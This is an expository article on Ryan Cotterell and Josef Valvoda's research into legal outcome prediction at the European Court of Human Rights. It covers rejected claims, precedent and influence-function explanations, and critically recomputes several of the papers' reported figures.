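# Ryan Cotterell and Josef Valvoda on explaining legal outcome prediction

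## Precedent and the prediction of court decisions

Legal outcome prediction is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with text. A program takes a written account of the facts of a case and predicts which laws the court will find breached. Researchers have built such programs for courts in many countries, including the UK, the US, France, Switzerland, China, Japan and India. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years.

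Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich and Josef Valvoda, who did this work at the University of Cambridge, study whether such programs use past cases as lawyers do. Their work appears mainly in two papers. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) deals with the claims that courts reject. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) traces predictions back to earlier cases.

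### From facts to precedent

A lawyer turns a client's grievance into claims, each alleging the breach of a particular law. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024), Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues write that the lawyer usually sends these claims to the other side in a brief, which sets out arguments and evidence, and that most disputes settle at this stage. If the dispute goes to trial, the court decides which version of the facts is correct and then applies the law to it. According to the paper, a judge may rule only on the claims the lawyer has made.

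The experiments use judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states that have ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. Each numbered right in the Convention is an Article. In *Dvořáček and Dvořáčková v. Slovakia*, a case about a child born with Down syndrome and a damaged heart and lungs, the claims concerned Articles 2, 6, 8 and 14. The court found breaches of Articles 2 and 6, which Cotterell and Valvoda call positive outcomes. It rejected the claims under Articles 8 and 14, which are negative outcomes. Every other Article has a null outcome because nobody claimed it and the court did not rule on it.

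A decided case becomes a precedent. In common law countries such as England, the US and India, later courts must follow it or explain why they depart from it. Judges in civil law countries such as France and Germany rely mainly on statutes, and earlier decisions carry some weight but are not binding.

A court can apply a precedent, distinguish it or overrule it, as two invented cases show. Suppose a prison opens every letter that a prisoner, Anna, writes to her lawyer, and the court finds a breach of Article 8, on private and family life. Later Ben complains that guards opened a letter to his lawyer, and the government replies that a sniffer dog had found drugs in the envelope. If the judges think the drugs make no legal difference, they apply Anna's case and Ben wins too. If they think the drugs justified the search, they distinguish Anna's case, so Ben loses but her case remains good law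 for ordinary letters. They could overrule Anna's case only by declaring it wrongly decided, which would take the protection away from every prisoner. Judges rarely do this because it unsettles the law.

Ben's file contains the same words whichever way the judges rule. The outcome depends on whether one difference between two similar cases matters in law, and a program that compares texts for overall similarity has no obvious way to decide that.

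### Why Strasbourg

The choice of court needs some defence, because the Strasbourg court has no formal doctrine of *stare decisis*, the rule that courts follow their past decisions. Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, including Cotterell and Teufel, concede this in *What About the Precedent* (2021) but argue that the court follows precedent in practice. They cite the court's own guidance for lawyers, a lecture by its former judge Boštjan Zupančič, and Yonatan Lupu and Erik Voeten's network analysis of the cases its judgments cite. The 2023 paper adds that the court's annual reports list cases in which the judges distinguished a precedent. This is good evidence that the court is habitually consistent, which is enough for a study of how judges use past cases. It is weaker support for the wording of the two main papers, which treat the court's past decisions as binding on later ones.

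Strasbourg judgments were also practical to use because they put the facts and the judges' arguments under separate headings, which most courts do not do. The facts section covers the events and the proceedings in national courts, and mentions neither the Articles nor the court's case law. The arguments section discusses both, so researchers can extract the precedents the judges cited. Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues had already collected about 11,000 of the judgments in English from the court's online database, HUDOC.

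The 2023 paper uses two versions of this material. The Chalkidis corpus records only the main claims in each case and covers 17 Articles after filtering. The outcome corpus, for which the authors extracted the full set of claims, covers 14. In the outcome corpus, 7,542 of the 8,372 training cases with a claim have at least one positive outcome. This is probably in part because the court screens applications, so models trained on judgments learn only from complaints that passed the screening. In 2020 the court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and decided 762 cases, according to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021).

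### The task and its score

In the standard form of the task, a model takes the facts of a case and predicts yes or no for each Article. For *Dvořáček*, the correct answer is 1 for Articles 2 and 6 and 0 for all others. Article 8, which the court considered and rejected, gets the same 0 as Article 10, which nobody raised. Cotterell and Valvoda start from this ambiguity when they criticize the neglect of rejected claims.

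A pre-trained language model does the reading. This is a neural network, such as Google's BERT, that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. It converts the facts into a long list of numbers, and a small classifier on top converts the list into a probability for each Article:

p(breach of Article k | facts) = σ(uₖ · ReLU(Vₖ · enc(facts)))

Here enc(facts) is the list of numbers from the language model, and Vₖ and uₖ are weights that the classifier learns for Article k. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, including those of the language model, so that the probabilities fit the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible.

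BERT can take in only 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the authors cut off the rest. This can remove most of the text. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, assembled a set of recent judgments on freedom of expression in which the facts and the relevant national law averaged 4,993 words. Yet in the 2023 paper, Longformer, a model that accepts 4,096 tokens, did not consistently beat BERT. Either the opening of the facts holds most of what these models can use, or they make poor use of the rest.

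The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, ten cases and 14 Articles give 140 yes-or-no answers. If the court found ten breaches and a model predicts eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that always answered no would be right 130 times out of 140, while its F1 would be zero. The 2023 paper reports F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the 2024 paper on a scale of 0 to 1. The 2023 paper also pools the answers for all Articles before computing the score (micro-averaging), so Articles that come up often count for more.

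### Facts written after the decision

The 2023 paper justifies using only the facts on the ground that they are the only input known before the court processes a case. The events are known by then, but the text describing them has not been written. Valvoda and colleagues themselves point out in their paper on ethics that judges write the facts section after deciding the outcome, as part of their justification. The choice of what to mention can hint at the result, which makes the task artificially easy.

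Independent critics have made the same objection more strongly. Medvedeva and McBride note that the parties often dispute the facts and change their accounts as the proceedings go on. The court then writes up only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing cannot give this text to a model because the court has not written it yet. By Medvedeva and McBride's count, only 12 of the 171 papers used data suitable for predicting future decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) treats the problem as data leakage, the machine-learning term for test material that reveals the answer.

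Medvedeva and colleagues measured the effect at Strasbourg. For some applications the court publishes a summary of the applicant's account, often years before it gives judgment. The researchers trained and tested models on the same cases, using either these early summaries or the facts from the final judgments. The best model reached an F1 of 0.92 on the judgments and 0.64 on the summaries. Hindsight may not account for the whole gap, since the summaries contain less information and give only the applicant's side, while the judgments include the state's reply.

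More recent evidence comes from the UK Employment Tribunal. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of individual claims from short machine-written summaries of the facts. Their corpus held 33,158 claims. One of their models used 5,000 three-word phrases, and a language model flagged 200 of these as giving away the result, for example "claimant failed to". A classifier given only the flagged phrases had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other results) of 56.07, compared with 62.27 for the full model. When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, its score fell only to 61.62.

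So the model used the giveaways but predicted almost as well without them, which counts against the view that such models learn nothing else. However, the flagging was rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model on only 53 per cent of them, so other giveaways may well have survived. Deleting phrases also cannot undo a judge's decision about which facts to report.

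Language models are now much stronger, but the input has not changed. Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the court's own version of the facts in 22 cases under Article 10, on freedom of expression, and told it which Article was at issue. It agreed with the court 77 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77 per cent. The difference between 77 and 82 per cent is a single case, so the test is too small to show much about the model's ability. But the model gained almost nothing over a constant guess once it knew the Article, which suggests that a good part of the usual task may be working out which Articles are at issue.

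As a remedy, Cotterell and Valvoda propose building datasets from lawyers' briefs. A brief is written before the decision and contains the arguments as well as the evidence, so a lawyer could use a model trained on briefs to estimate how a particular argument would fare. Medvedeva and McBride also want documents from before the decision, but they warn that a brief typically presents one party's claims and may omit relevant information. Briefs are also hard to obtain, since few courts publish them (the US Supreme Court is an exception), and confidentiality rules would limit their use. The one study they cite that used briefs, by Tippett and colleagues, reported a Matthews correlation of 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who switch to briefs should expect lower scores than those usually reported in the literature.

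### Arguments or facts

Briefs would add the arguments in the new case. The 2021 study by Valvoda and colleagues examined the arguments in old cases, using a prediction model to test a long-running dispute in legal theory. Lawyers agree that only part of a precedent binds later courts, the *ratio decidendi* or reason for the decision, but disagree about where to find it. Lord Halsbury located it in the judge's reasoning in 1907, while Arthur Goodhart, writing in 1930, located it in the facts of the case together with the outcome. In the invented example, Halsbury would look in Anna's judgment for a rule about lawyers' letters, and Goodhart would ask how closely Ben's circumstances match hers.

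The researchers treated this as a question about information. They trained a Longformer to predict outcomes from the facts of the new case alone, and then again with text from the precedents that the judges had cited. For each version, they measured the remaining uncertainty about the outcome in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The drop in uncertainty when the precedent text is added estimates how much information that text shares with the outcome, beyond what the new facts provide.

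| Input to the model | Uncertainty left (nats) | Reduction (nats) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | – | – |
| The same, plus facts and outcomes of precedents (Goodhart) | 2.81 | 0.18 | 6 |
| The same, plus arguments and outcomes of precedents (Halsbury) | 2.68 | 0.31 | 10 |

The results support Halsbury's view, and the difference is statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for the arguments, but only 0.31 agrees with the other figures in the table. The paper also gives the difference as 58 per cent, which is the ratio of the facts' 0.18 nats to the arguments' 0.31. By the table's figures, the arguments supply about 72 per cent more information than the facts.

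This may not fully settle the dispute. The average case in the corpus had about ten precedents, but these had to fit into 512 tokens in total, so the model received only a fragment of what the judges had cited. The arguments also name Articles, which the facts never do. Part of the arguments' advantage may therefore come from identifying which rights were at stake, and we would learn little about legal reasoning from that.

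The pattern also varies by Article. The precedents' facts were more informative for Articles 2 (right to life), 4 (slavery and forced labour), 9 (freedom of thought) and 11 (freedom of assembly), although the authors warn that there were too few cases per Article for conclusive tests. They suggest that judges fall back on comparing facts where a right is vague or full of exceptions, and contrast Article 2 with the flat prohibition of torture in Article 3, where the precedents' arguments were more informative. Article 10 fits this explanation badly, because its text contains a long list of permitted restrictions, yet the arguments gave 0.034 nats and the facts only 0.003.

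Valvoda and colleagues concluded that outcome prediction models should use the arguments in past cases as well as the facts. Their study took the precedents from the finished judgment, so anyone forecasting a decision this way would first have to guess which precedents the judges would cite. The models in the two later papers still receive only the facts.

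## Predicting which claims a court will reject

A rejected claim matters to later litigants as much as a successful one. A government defending itself in Strasbourg looks for past complaints that failed on similar facts, while the applicant looks for ones that succeeded. In their 2023 paper, Valvoda and colleagues describe a positive outcome as expanding the law's scope by bringing new facts under an Article, and a negative outcome as contracting it by excluding them. Reed Lawlor drew the same distinction in 1963, using the terms "pro-precedent" and "con-precedent".

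The usual yes-or-no label loses this information, because a rejected claim gets the same 0 as an Article that nobody raised. When a model trained on such labels gives a low probability for Article 8, a lawyer cannot tell whether the claim would probably fail or the facts have nothing to do with private and family life. The authors therefore have the model predict one of three outcomes for each Article: positive, negative or null.

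### Two assumptions about courts

The authors assume that the Articles are independent of each other given the facts. The probability of a complete set of claims and outcomes is then a product with one factor per Article:

p(claims, outcomes | facts) = ∏ₖ p(claimₖ, outcomeₖ | facts)

They argue that each Article protects a separate right, so a breach of Article 3 (torture) does not entail a breach of Article 6 (fair trial). But two events can be statistically related even though neither entails the other. In *Dvořáček*, the paper's own sample case, the judges found breaches of Articles 2 and 6 because the Slovak courts had taken so long over the family's lawsuit, according to the judgment on BAILII, a free online archive of court decisions. They then held that "no separate issue" arose from the delay under Article 8, so the result under that Article depended on the results under Articles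 2 and 6. The authors suggest relaxing the independence assumption in future work.

They also assume that a court rules on an Article if and only if the applicant has claimed it:

p(null | claimed, facts) = 0

p(null | not claimed, facts) = 1

This is a fair approximation, but it understates the Strasbourg court's freedom. In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany* (2018), parents complained under Article 8 and also invoked Articles 6, 9 and 14 and a right in the Convention's first protocol. In the full judgment, available on lagen.nu, the court calls itself "master of the characterisation to be given in law to the facts" and examines all the complaints under Article 8 alone, without ruling separately on the other rights.

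### The models

The simple model consists of two unconnected classifiers. One is the standard classifier for breaches. The other has the same form but separates negative outcomes from positive and null ones:

p(negative | facts) = σ(u′ₖ · ReLU(V′ₖ · enc′(facts)))

The primes mark weights that the negative classifier learns separately. Both probabilities can exceed one half, so the simple model can predict both that the court will find a breach and that it will reject the claim. The paper also tests a multi-task version, in which the two classifiers share one language model, and this version can make the same contradictory prediction.

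The joint model makes a single choice among the three outcomes:

p(outcome | facts) = softmax(Uₖ · ReLU(Vₖ · enc(facts)))

Here Uₖ gives three scores, one each for positive, negative and null. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, so the three probabilities add up to 1.

The claim-outcome model divides the work as a court case does. A claim classifier estimates the probability that a lawyer would claim the Article, and an outcome classifier estimates the probability that the claim would succeed. Each has its own language model, and the results combine as follows:

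p(positive | facts) = p(breach | claimed, facts) × p(claimed | facts)

p(negative | facts) = (1 − p(breach | claimed, facts)) × p(claimed | facts)

p(null | facts) = 1 − p(claimed | facts)

In the case of Ben, the prisoner whose letter contained drugs, suppose the claim classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that his lawyer will claim Article 8, and the outcome classifier gives 0.4 that the claim will succeed. The probability of a positive outcome is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, that of a negative outcome is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and that of a null outcome is 0.10. The model predicts the most probable outcome, a rejection, and can do so without having learned what a typical rejection looks like.

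The training does not quite fit these formulas. The outcome classifier should learn only from Articles that somebody claimed if its output of 0.4 is to be the chance of success given a claim. The authors instead train it to separate positive outcomes from negative and null outcomes together, so it estimates the overall chance of a breach, which already allows for the possibility that nobody makes the claim. Multiplying by the claim probability then counts that possibility twice. In Ben's case, a perfect outcome classifier would give 0.36 instead of 0.4, and the model would predict 0.32 positive, 0.58 negative and 0.10 null.

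Ben still loses, but in other cases the prediction changes. If the chance of a claim is 0.7 and the chance of success given a claim is also 0.7, the correct probabilities are 0.49 positive, 0.21 negative and 0.30 null, so the model should predict a breach. Double counting changes these to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, so it predicts a rejection instead. The error always moves probability from positive to negative, so some of the model's success at predicting rejections may come from this bias. Retraining the outcome classifier on claimed Articles alone would show how much.

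### Results on two corpora

The authors trained every model with three encoders: BERT, Longformer and LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal text. In the outcome corpus, 4,413 of the 8,372 training cases have at least one negative outcome. The F1 scores on its 1,034 test cases were:

| Model | Positive: BERT | Positive: LEGAL-BERT | Positive: Longformer | Negative: BERT | Negative: LEGAL-BERT | Negative: Longformer |
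|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.06 | 74.85 | 74.12 | 6.62 | 10.09 | 6.72 |
| Multi-task | 75.75 | 76.73 | 75.83 | 12.90 | 9.44 | 12.34 |
| Joint | 76.24 | 76.96 | 77.15 | 17.43 | 21.93 | 16.24 |
| Claim-outcome | 74.80 | 74.90 | 74.23 | 24.01 | 21.83 | 20.55 |

Random guessing scored 11.12 on negative outcomes, so the simple model did worse than chance by this measure. The paper's main comparison is between 75.06 on positive outcomes and 10.09 on negative ones. It attributes both scores to the same model, but 75.06 comes from BERT and 10.09 from LEGAL-BERT. BERT scored 6.62 on negative outcomes, so the error slightly understates the gap.

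The joint model has the best score on positive outcomes, 77.15, and the claim-outcome model has the best on negative ones, 24.01. But on negative outcomes, the joint model achieves more than half of the claim-outcome model's gain over the simple model with every encoder, and with LEGAL-BERT it scores slightly higher than the claim-outcome model. On this corpus, making the model predict one of three outcomes seems to matter more than giving it a separate claim classifier.

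The results differ on the Chalkidis corpus, which records only the main claims. Rejections are rarer there, with at least one in 2,259 of 8,836 training cases. Neither the simple nor the joint model scored above 2 on rejections, while the claim-outcome model scored between 13.05 and 14.84. This is the main reason the authors judge it the better model overall. But a bias towards predicting rejections helps most where other models rarely predict them, so this advantage also needs checking against the double counting.

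### Distinguishing as an explanation

A shortage of examples does not explain the low scores. In the outcome corpus, rejections outnumber breaches in the training data for Article 8 (796 to 654) and for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy (1,197 to 1,031). The models still did worse on the rejections, and for Article 13 the simple and multi-task models identified none correctly. These Articles are a good test because, under each, the two outcomes are about equally rare in the training set.

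The authors suggest instead that rejections have no typical pattern. A lawyer builds a claim on precedents in which the applicant won. To reject the claim, the judges must distinguish those precedents, and the difference they rely on changes from case to case. If so, rejections need not resemble each other the way breaches do. They observe in support that when the court distinguishes a precedent, the outcome is almost always negative.

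That observation does not show that most rejections involve distinguishing, which is what they need to show. The citation counts that Valvoda and Cotterell published in 2024 suggest otherwise. Judges who rejected a claim cited an earlier rejection 296 times and an earlier breach only 114 times. These counts are rough, because the authors inferred how judges used a precedent from the outcomes of the two cases, not from the judges' words. They also counted a precedent as distinguished only if both cases involved the same claims, which may lower the figure of 114. Still, the counts give little support to the view that rejections depend overwhelmingly on distinguishing.

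The 2023 paper's main illustration is *Wetjen*, in which German authorities had taken children away from parents whose religious community practised caning, and the court found no breach of Article 8. The paper compares it with two Article 8 cases in the training set. In *Neulinger and Shuruk v. Switzerland*, a mother resisted the return of her child to a father who had joined an ultra-orthodox Jewish movement, and the court found a breach. In *Süß v. Germany*, the state had denied a divorced father access to his daughter because the parents quarrelled during visits, and the court found no breach. *Wetjen* looks more like *Shuruk*, since both involve religion and violence in the family. The paper argues that a lawyer would easily see that it belongs with *Süß*, where the state was also protecting a child.

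The best claim-outcome model predicted *Wetjen* correctly, while the best simple models got it wrong. The authors say this is because the simple positive classifier treats *Süß* as if it had nothing to do with Article 8, and the simple negative classifier does the same with *Shuruk*, whereas the claim classifier learns that both cases concern Article 8. This could explain how the model recognized that Article 8 was at stake in *Wetjen*, but not how it predicted the result, since one of the two earlier claims succeeded and the other failed.

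The judges in *Wetjen* also did not distinguish *Shuruk*, where the claim had succeeded. They cited it with approval for the principle that a child needs both family ties and a safe environment, and again for the rule that the state should remove children only as a last resort. They cited *Süß* on the parents' right to take part in the decision. They then applied the court's usual balancing test and rejected the claim because the German courts had heard the family, had enough evidence that the children risked caning, and had found that no milder measure would protect them.

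The better model predicts claims and breaches, both of which are fairly easy to predict, and derives the rejections from the difference between them. The authors concede that its advantage does not come from having learned any law.

### Where the errors fall

A later study shows which mistakes such models make. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, trained a three-way LEGAL-BERT model that closely resembles the joint model. Their test set has the same size as that of the outcome corpus, 1,034 cases with 14 Articles each, and they published the full table of predictions:

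| Correct outcome | Predicted null | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 12,117 | 109 | 53 | 12,279 |
| Positive | 258 | 1,056 | 41 | 1,355 |
| Negative | 580 | 175 | 87 | 842 |

The model identified only 87 of the 842 negative outcomes. It labelled 175 positive and 580 null, so in about three quarters of its errors on rejections it treated the Article as unclaimed. Difficulty with distinguishing would most naturally produce the other 175 errors, where the model detected a claim but predicted the wrong result. The model detected successful claims much more often, labelling 19 per cent of them null, compared with 69 per cent of rejected claims.

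Some of the 580 missed claims may reflect the model's uncertainty about the result. If the model assigns 0.3 to positive, 0.3 to negative and 0.4 to null, it predicts null even though its probabilities for a claim total 0.6. The table does not include the model's probabilities, which researchers would need to find out how often this happened.

The table also helps in comparing the model with random guessing. Only about 6 per cent of the correct answers are negative. Tossing a coin for each answer would find half of them but raise thousands of false alarms, giving an F1 of about 10. The LEGAL-BERT model's F1 was only 17, but when it predicted a rejection, it was right 48 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for the coin. It had learned something about rejections, though it predicted them very rarely.

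The high scores on positive outcomes need a similar correction. Applicants made 2,197 claims in the test set, and 1,355 of them succeeded. Someone who knew what the applicants had claimed and predicted a breach for every claim would have an F1 of 76.3, between the simple model's 75.06 and the joint model's 77.15. The models have a harder task because they must infer the claims from the facts, but a score in the mid-70s is still no evidence that a model can tell a strong claim from a weak one.

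### What counts as a rejection

Rejected claims may be hard to detect partly because the negative label covers many different outcomes. In *Dvořáček*, Articles 8 and 14 both have negative labels, but the court never decided that Slovakia had respected those rights. It dismissed part of the Article 8 complaint as premature because the family's lawsuit was still pending, and held that the rest raised no separate issue. The Article 14 complaint was that the Slovak judges had favoured the other side, and the court dismissed it in two sentences as manifestly ill-founded. A model can hardly predict from the facts that a lawyer will add such a complaint.

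Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, found the same problem in the 2019 collection of judgments from which the outcome corpus derives. Of 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation", only 652 were real non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court never reached the substance of the complaint. The outcome corpus cannot have inherited this error in full, because it has only 1,026 cases without a positive outcome, while the 2019 collection contains 3,770 wholly inadmissible cases. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the outcome corpus's negative labels come from inadmissible complaints.

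Faulty labels are probably not the whole explanation. The 2021 data behind the Chalkidis corpus are much cleaner, since 726 of the 762 non-violations in the training set are real, yet the models did even worse at predicting rejections there.

Namazov and colleagues also built a new corpus without the inadmissible cases. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT on 1,573 violation and 1,573 non-violation cases, and it reached an F1 of 0.77, where guessing would give about 0.5. This task has no null outcome, so the model did not have to identify which Articles the applicant had claimed. The result suggests that rejections have recognizable features, at least in texts that the court wrote after deciding.

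### Newer models

The three-way scores all come from BERT-era models. The 2023 paper's models took at most an hour each to train on a single graphics card, and far stronger models now exist. No three-way test of a current model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The GPT-5.4 experiment by Raina and colleagues comes closest, but they told the model that Article 10 was at issue, which removes the step at which LEGAL-BERT seems to have missed most of the rejections. Only five of their 22 cases ended in a rejection, and the model leaned towards predicting violations.

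One of those cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, does fit the idea that a rejection can depend on a fine distinction. It concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that these are riskier than published books, because outsiders can hide messages in them and prison staff cannot reasonably check them all. It found the restriction proportionate. GPT-5.4 worked through the standard steps of an Article 10 analysis but missed the difference between such papers and published books.

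## Tracing a prediction back to past cases

An F1 score does not explain any single prediction. Valvoda and Cotterell try to find the past cases behind each prediction. They argue that lawyers and judges, who already reason from old cases to new ones, could check this kind of explanation without extra training.

Cotterell and Valvoda treat the training set as the model's body of precedent because the model learns to predict outcomes only from those cases. This is true of the final stage of training, but LEGAL-BERT had already been trained on other legal texts, and the method cannot trace what it learned from them.

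### From retraining to an influence score

Suppose Anna's case is in the training set and Ben's is a test case. The direct way to measure how much the model relies on Anna's case is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the loss on Ben's case changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct outcomes, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. One training run takes up to two hours on a single graphics card, so repeating this for each of the 8,344 training cases could take nearly two years.

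Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining. They ask what would happen if Anna's case counted slightly more in training, by a small amount ε. The model's best weights would then shift by approximately

change in weights = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(Anna)

Here ∇ℓ(Anna) is the gradient of the loss on Anna's case, which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights. Where the loss curves sharply, Anna's case can change the weights only a little, because a larger change would raise the loss on the other training cases too much.

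Multiplying this shift by the gradient for Ben's case gives the change in his loss. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

ι(Anna, Ben) = −∇ℓ(Ben)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(Anna)

For example, if a model has one weight, a gradient of −2 for Anna's case, a gradient of −3 for Ben's and a Hessian of 10, the score is −(−3) × 1/10 × (−2) = −0.6. The score is negative because giving Anna's case more weight in training lowers the loss on Ben's, so her case helps the model predict his. Deleting her case means setting ε to −1/8,344, which would raise Ben's loss by about 0.00007.

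BERT has about 110 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 12 quadrillion entries, far too many to compute. Early implementations instead estimated the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by repeated approximation, according to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). Valvoda and Cotterell used a version of Koh and Liang's original program.

### Four types of precedent

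The authors then compared these scores with the judges' use of precedent. They call a past case applied if its outcome matches that of the new case, and distinguished if the outcome is the opposite. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the outcome of the past case. Their example is an imaginary legal system with four laws:

| Case | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 | Law 4 | Type of precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
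| New case | null | positive | negative | null | – |
| Past case 1 | null | positive | null | null | Applied positive |
| Past case 2 | null | null | negative | null | Applied negative |
| Past case 3 | null | null | positive | null | Distinguished positive |
| Past case 4 | null | negative | null | null | Distinguished negative |
| Past case 5 | null | null | null | positive | None |

The example follows a looser rule than the experiments, since past cases 3 and 4 each share only one of the new case's two claims.

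Cotterell and Valvoda applied these labels to two sets of past cases. Cited precedents are those that the judges name in their arguments. Claimed precedents are all past cases in which applicants claimed the same Articles, whether or not the judges mention them. The cited set is closer to what the judges used, but it is incomplete. The claimed set includes many cases that have little to do with the facts of the case.

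Valvoda and Cotterell write that they kept only training cases that at least one test case cites, which implies at least 8,344 citations. Yet the four types of cited precedent contain only 2,501 in total. Either at least 70 per cent of the citations fit none of the types, or the filtering did not work as described.

### The reported results

Cotterell and Valvoda measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two lists by rank. It is 1 if the lists have the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. One list held the influence score for every pair of a training case and a test case, and the other held a 1 for each pair that was a precedent of a given type and a 0 for the rest. The correlation is therefore positive if precedents of that type tend to have higher scores than other pairs.

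| Type of precedent | Simple, BERT | Simple, LEGAL-BERT | Joint, BERT | Joint, LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied positive, cited | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Applied positive, claimed | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| Applied negative, cited | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Applied negative, claimed | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Distinguished positive, cited | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
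| Distinguished positive, claimed | −0.012 | −0.026 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Distinguished negative, cited | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Distinguished negative, claimed | −0.023 | −0.023 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| All types together | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| F1 on outcomes | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The highest correlation is 0.180, for claimed applied-positive precedents. The correlations for distinguished precedents are close to zero in the joint model and negative in the simple one. Cotterell and Valvoda conclude that the models rely mainly on one kind of precedent and lack the legal understanding needed to distinguish cases.

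They also find that models with a higher F1 do not necessarily agree more closely with judges. The joint LEGAL-BERT model predicts outcomes best but has an overall correlation of only 0.085, while the simple BERT model predicts them worst and reaches 0.137. This finding is based on four models whose F1 scores differ by at most 0.04. In both the simple and joint designs, LEGAL-BERT has a higher F1 and a higher overall correlation than BERT, so the finding comes entirely from the contrast between the two designs.

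In a second test, Cotterell and Valvoda used the scores to retrieve precedents, counting a training case as a precedent if its score exceeded a learned threshold. The best model had an F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.18 for random guessing. They note that the winning teams in COLIEE, a competition in legal text processing, scored 0.19 in 2021 and 0.37 in 2022 on a similar task with Canadian cases. The comparison is loose because F1 depends heavily on how common precedents are in the collection.

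Valvoda and Cotterell also considered whether the models follow precedents that support their own predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. To test this, they relabelled the precedents as if each prediction were the court's decision. The correlations fell, which they take as further evidence that the models do not follow the doctrine of precedent. Their text gives the best result as 0.011, less than a tenth of the original figure, but their table shows 0.032 for the simple LEGAL-BERT model, about a fifth of the original.

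Part of this fall may come from how the score is defined. As written, the formula measures the loss against the court's outcome. If the model wrongly predicts that Ben will win, the past cases that led to that prediction raise the loss and so look harmful. A fairer test would measure the loss against the model's own prediction.

### How high the correlations could go

Spearman's correlation cannot reach 1 when one of the lists contains only ones and zeros, so a correlation of 0.013 may be less negligible than it looks. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) explains more generally that discrete data usually narrow the correlation's possible range. The following calculation uses published figures from Valvoda and Cotterell's paper but does not appear in it.

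Let p be the share of pairs with a 1. The best possible result is for all of these pairs to have the highest scores. With ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance of rank and label is then p(1 − p)/2. The variance of the ranks is 1/12 and that of the labels is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the ceiling:

maximum correlation = √(3p(1 − p))

There are 8,344 × 913, or about 7.6 million, pairs of training and test cases. If the paper's counts of precedents refer to these pairs, the value for the 2,012 cited applied-positive precedents can be at most 0.028, so the observed 0.013 is nearly half the maximum. The value for the 643,377 claimed ones can be at most 0.48, and the observed value is 0.180.

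The retrieval test suggests that the counts refer to these pairs. The claimed precedents make up about 11 per cent of all pairs, so tossing a coin for each pair would give an F1 of 0.18, the same as the paper's random baseline.

The correlation, r, also determines the average percentile of the precedents when all pairs are ranked by score, which is 50 + 100r√((1 − p)/(12p)). Pairs chosen at random would average 50. For the LEGAL-BERT models, the results are:

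| Type of precedent | Pairs | Ceiling | Average percentile, simple | Average percentile, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied positive, cited | 2,012 | 0.028 | 73 | 64 |
| Applied positive, claimed | 643,377 | 0.482 | 67 | 57 |
| Applied negative, cited | 296 | 0.011 | 64 | 69 |
| Applied negative, claimed | 129,239 | 0.224 | 56 | 57 |
| Distinguished positive, cited | 114 | 0.007 | 28 | 50 |
| Distinguished positive, claimed | 54,099 | 0.145 | 41 | 57 |
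| Distinguished negative, cited | 79 | 0.006 | 32 | 50 |
| Distinguished negative, claimed | 30,203 | 0.109 | 39 | 52 |

The percentiles for cited distinguished precedents could be off by four or five points, because the paper rounds its correlations to three decimals.

The simple model ranks applied precedents well above average and distinguished ones well below. The joint model shows this contrast only for cited precedents. Cotterell and Valvoda emphasize that the joint model's correlation is nearly four times as high for applied as for distinguished precedents, but among claimed positive precedents, both types average the 57th percentile. The correlations differ because distinguished precedents are so rare.

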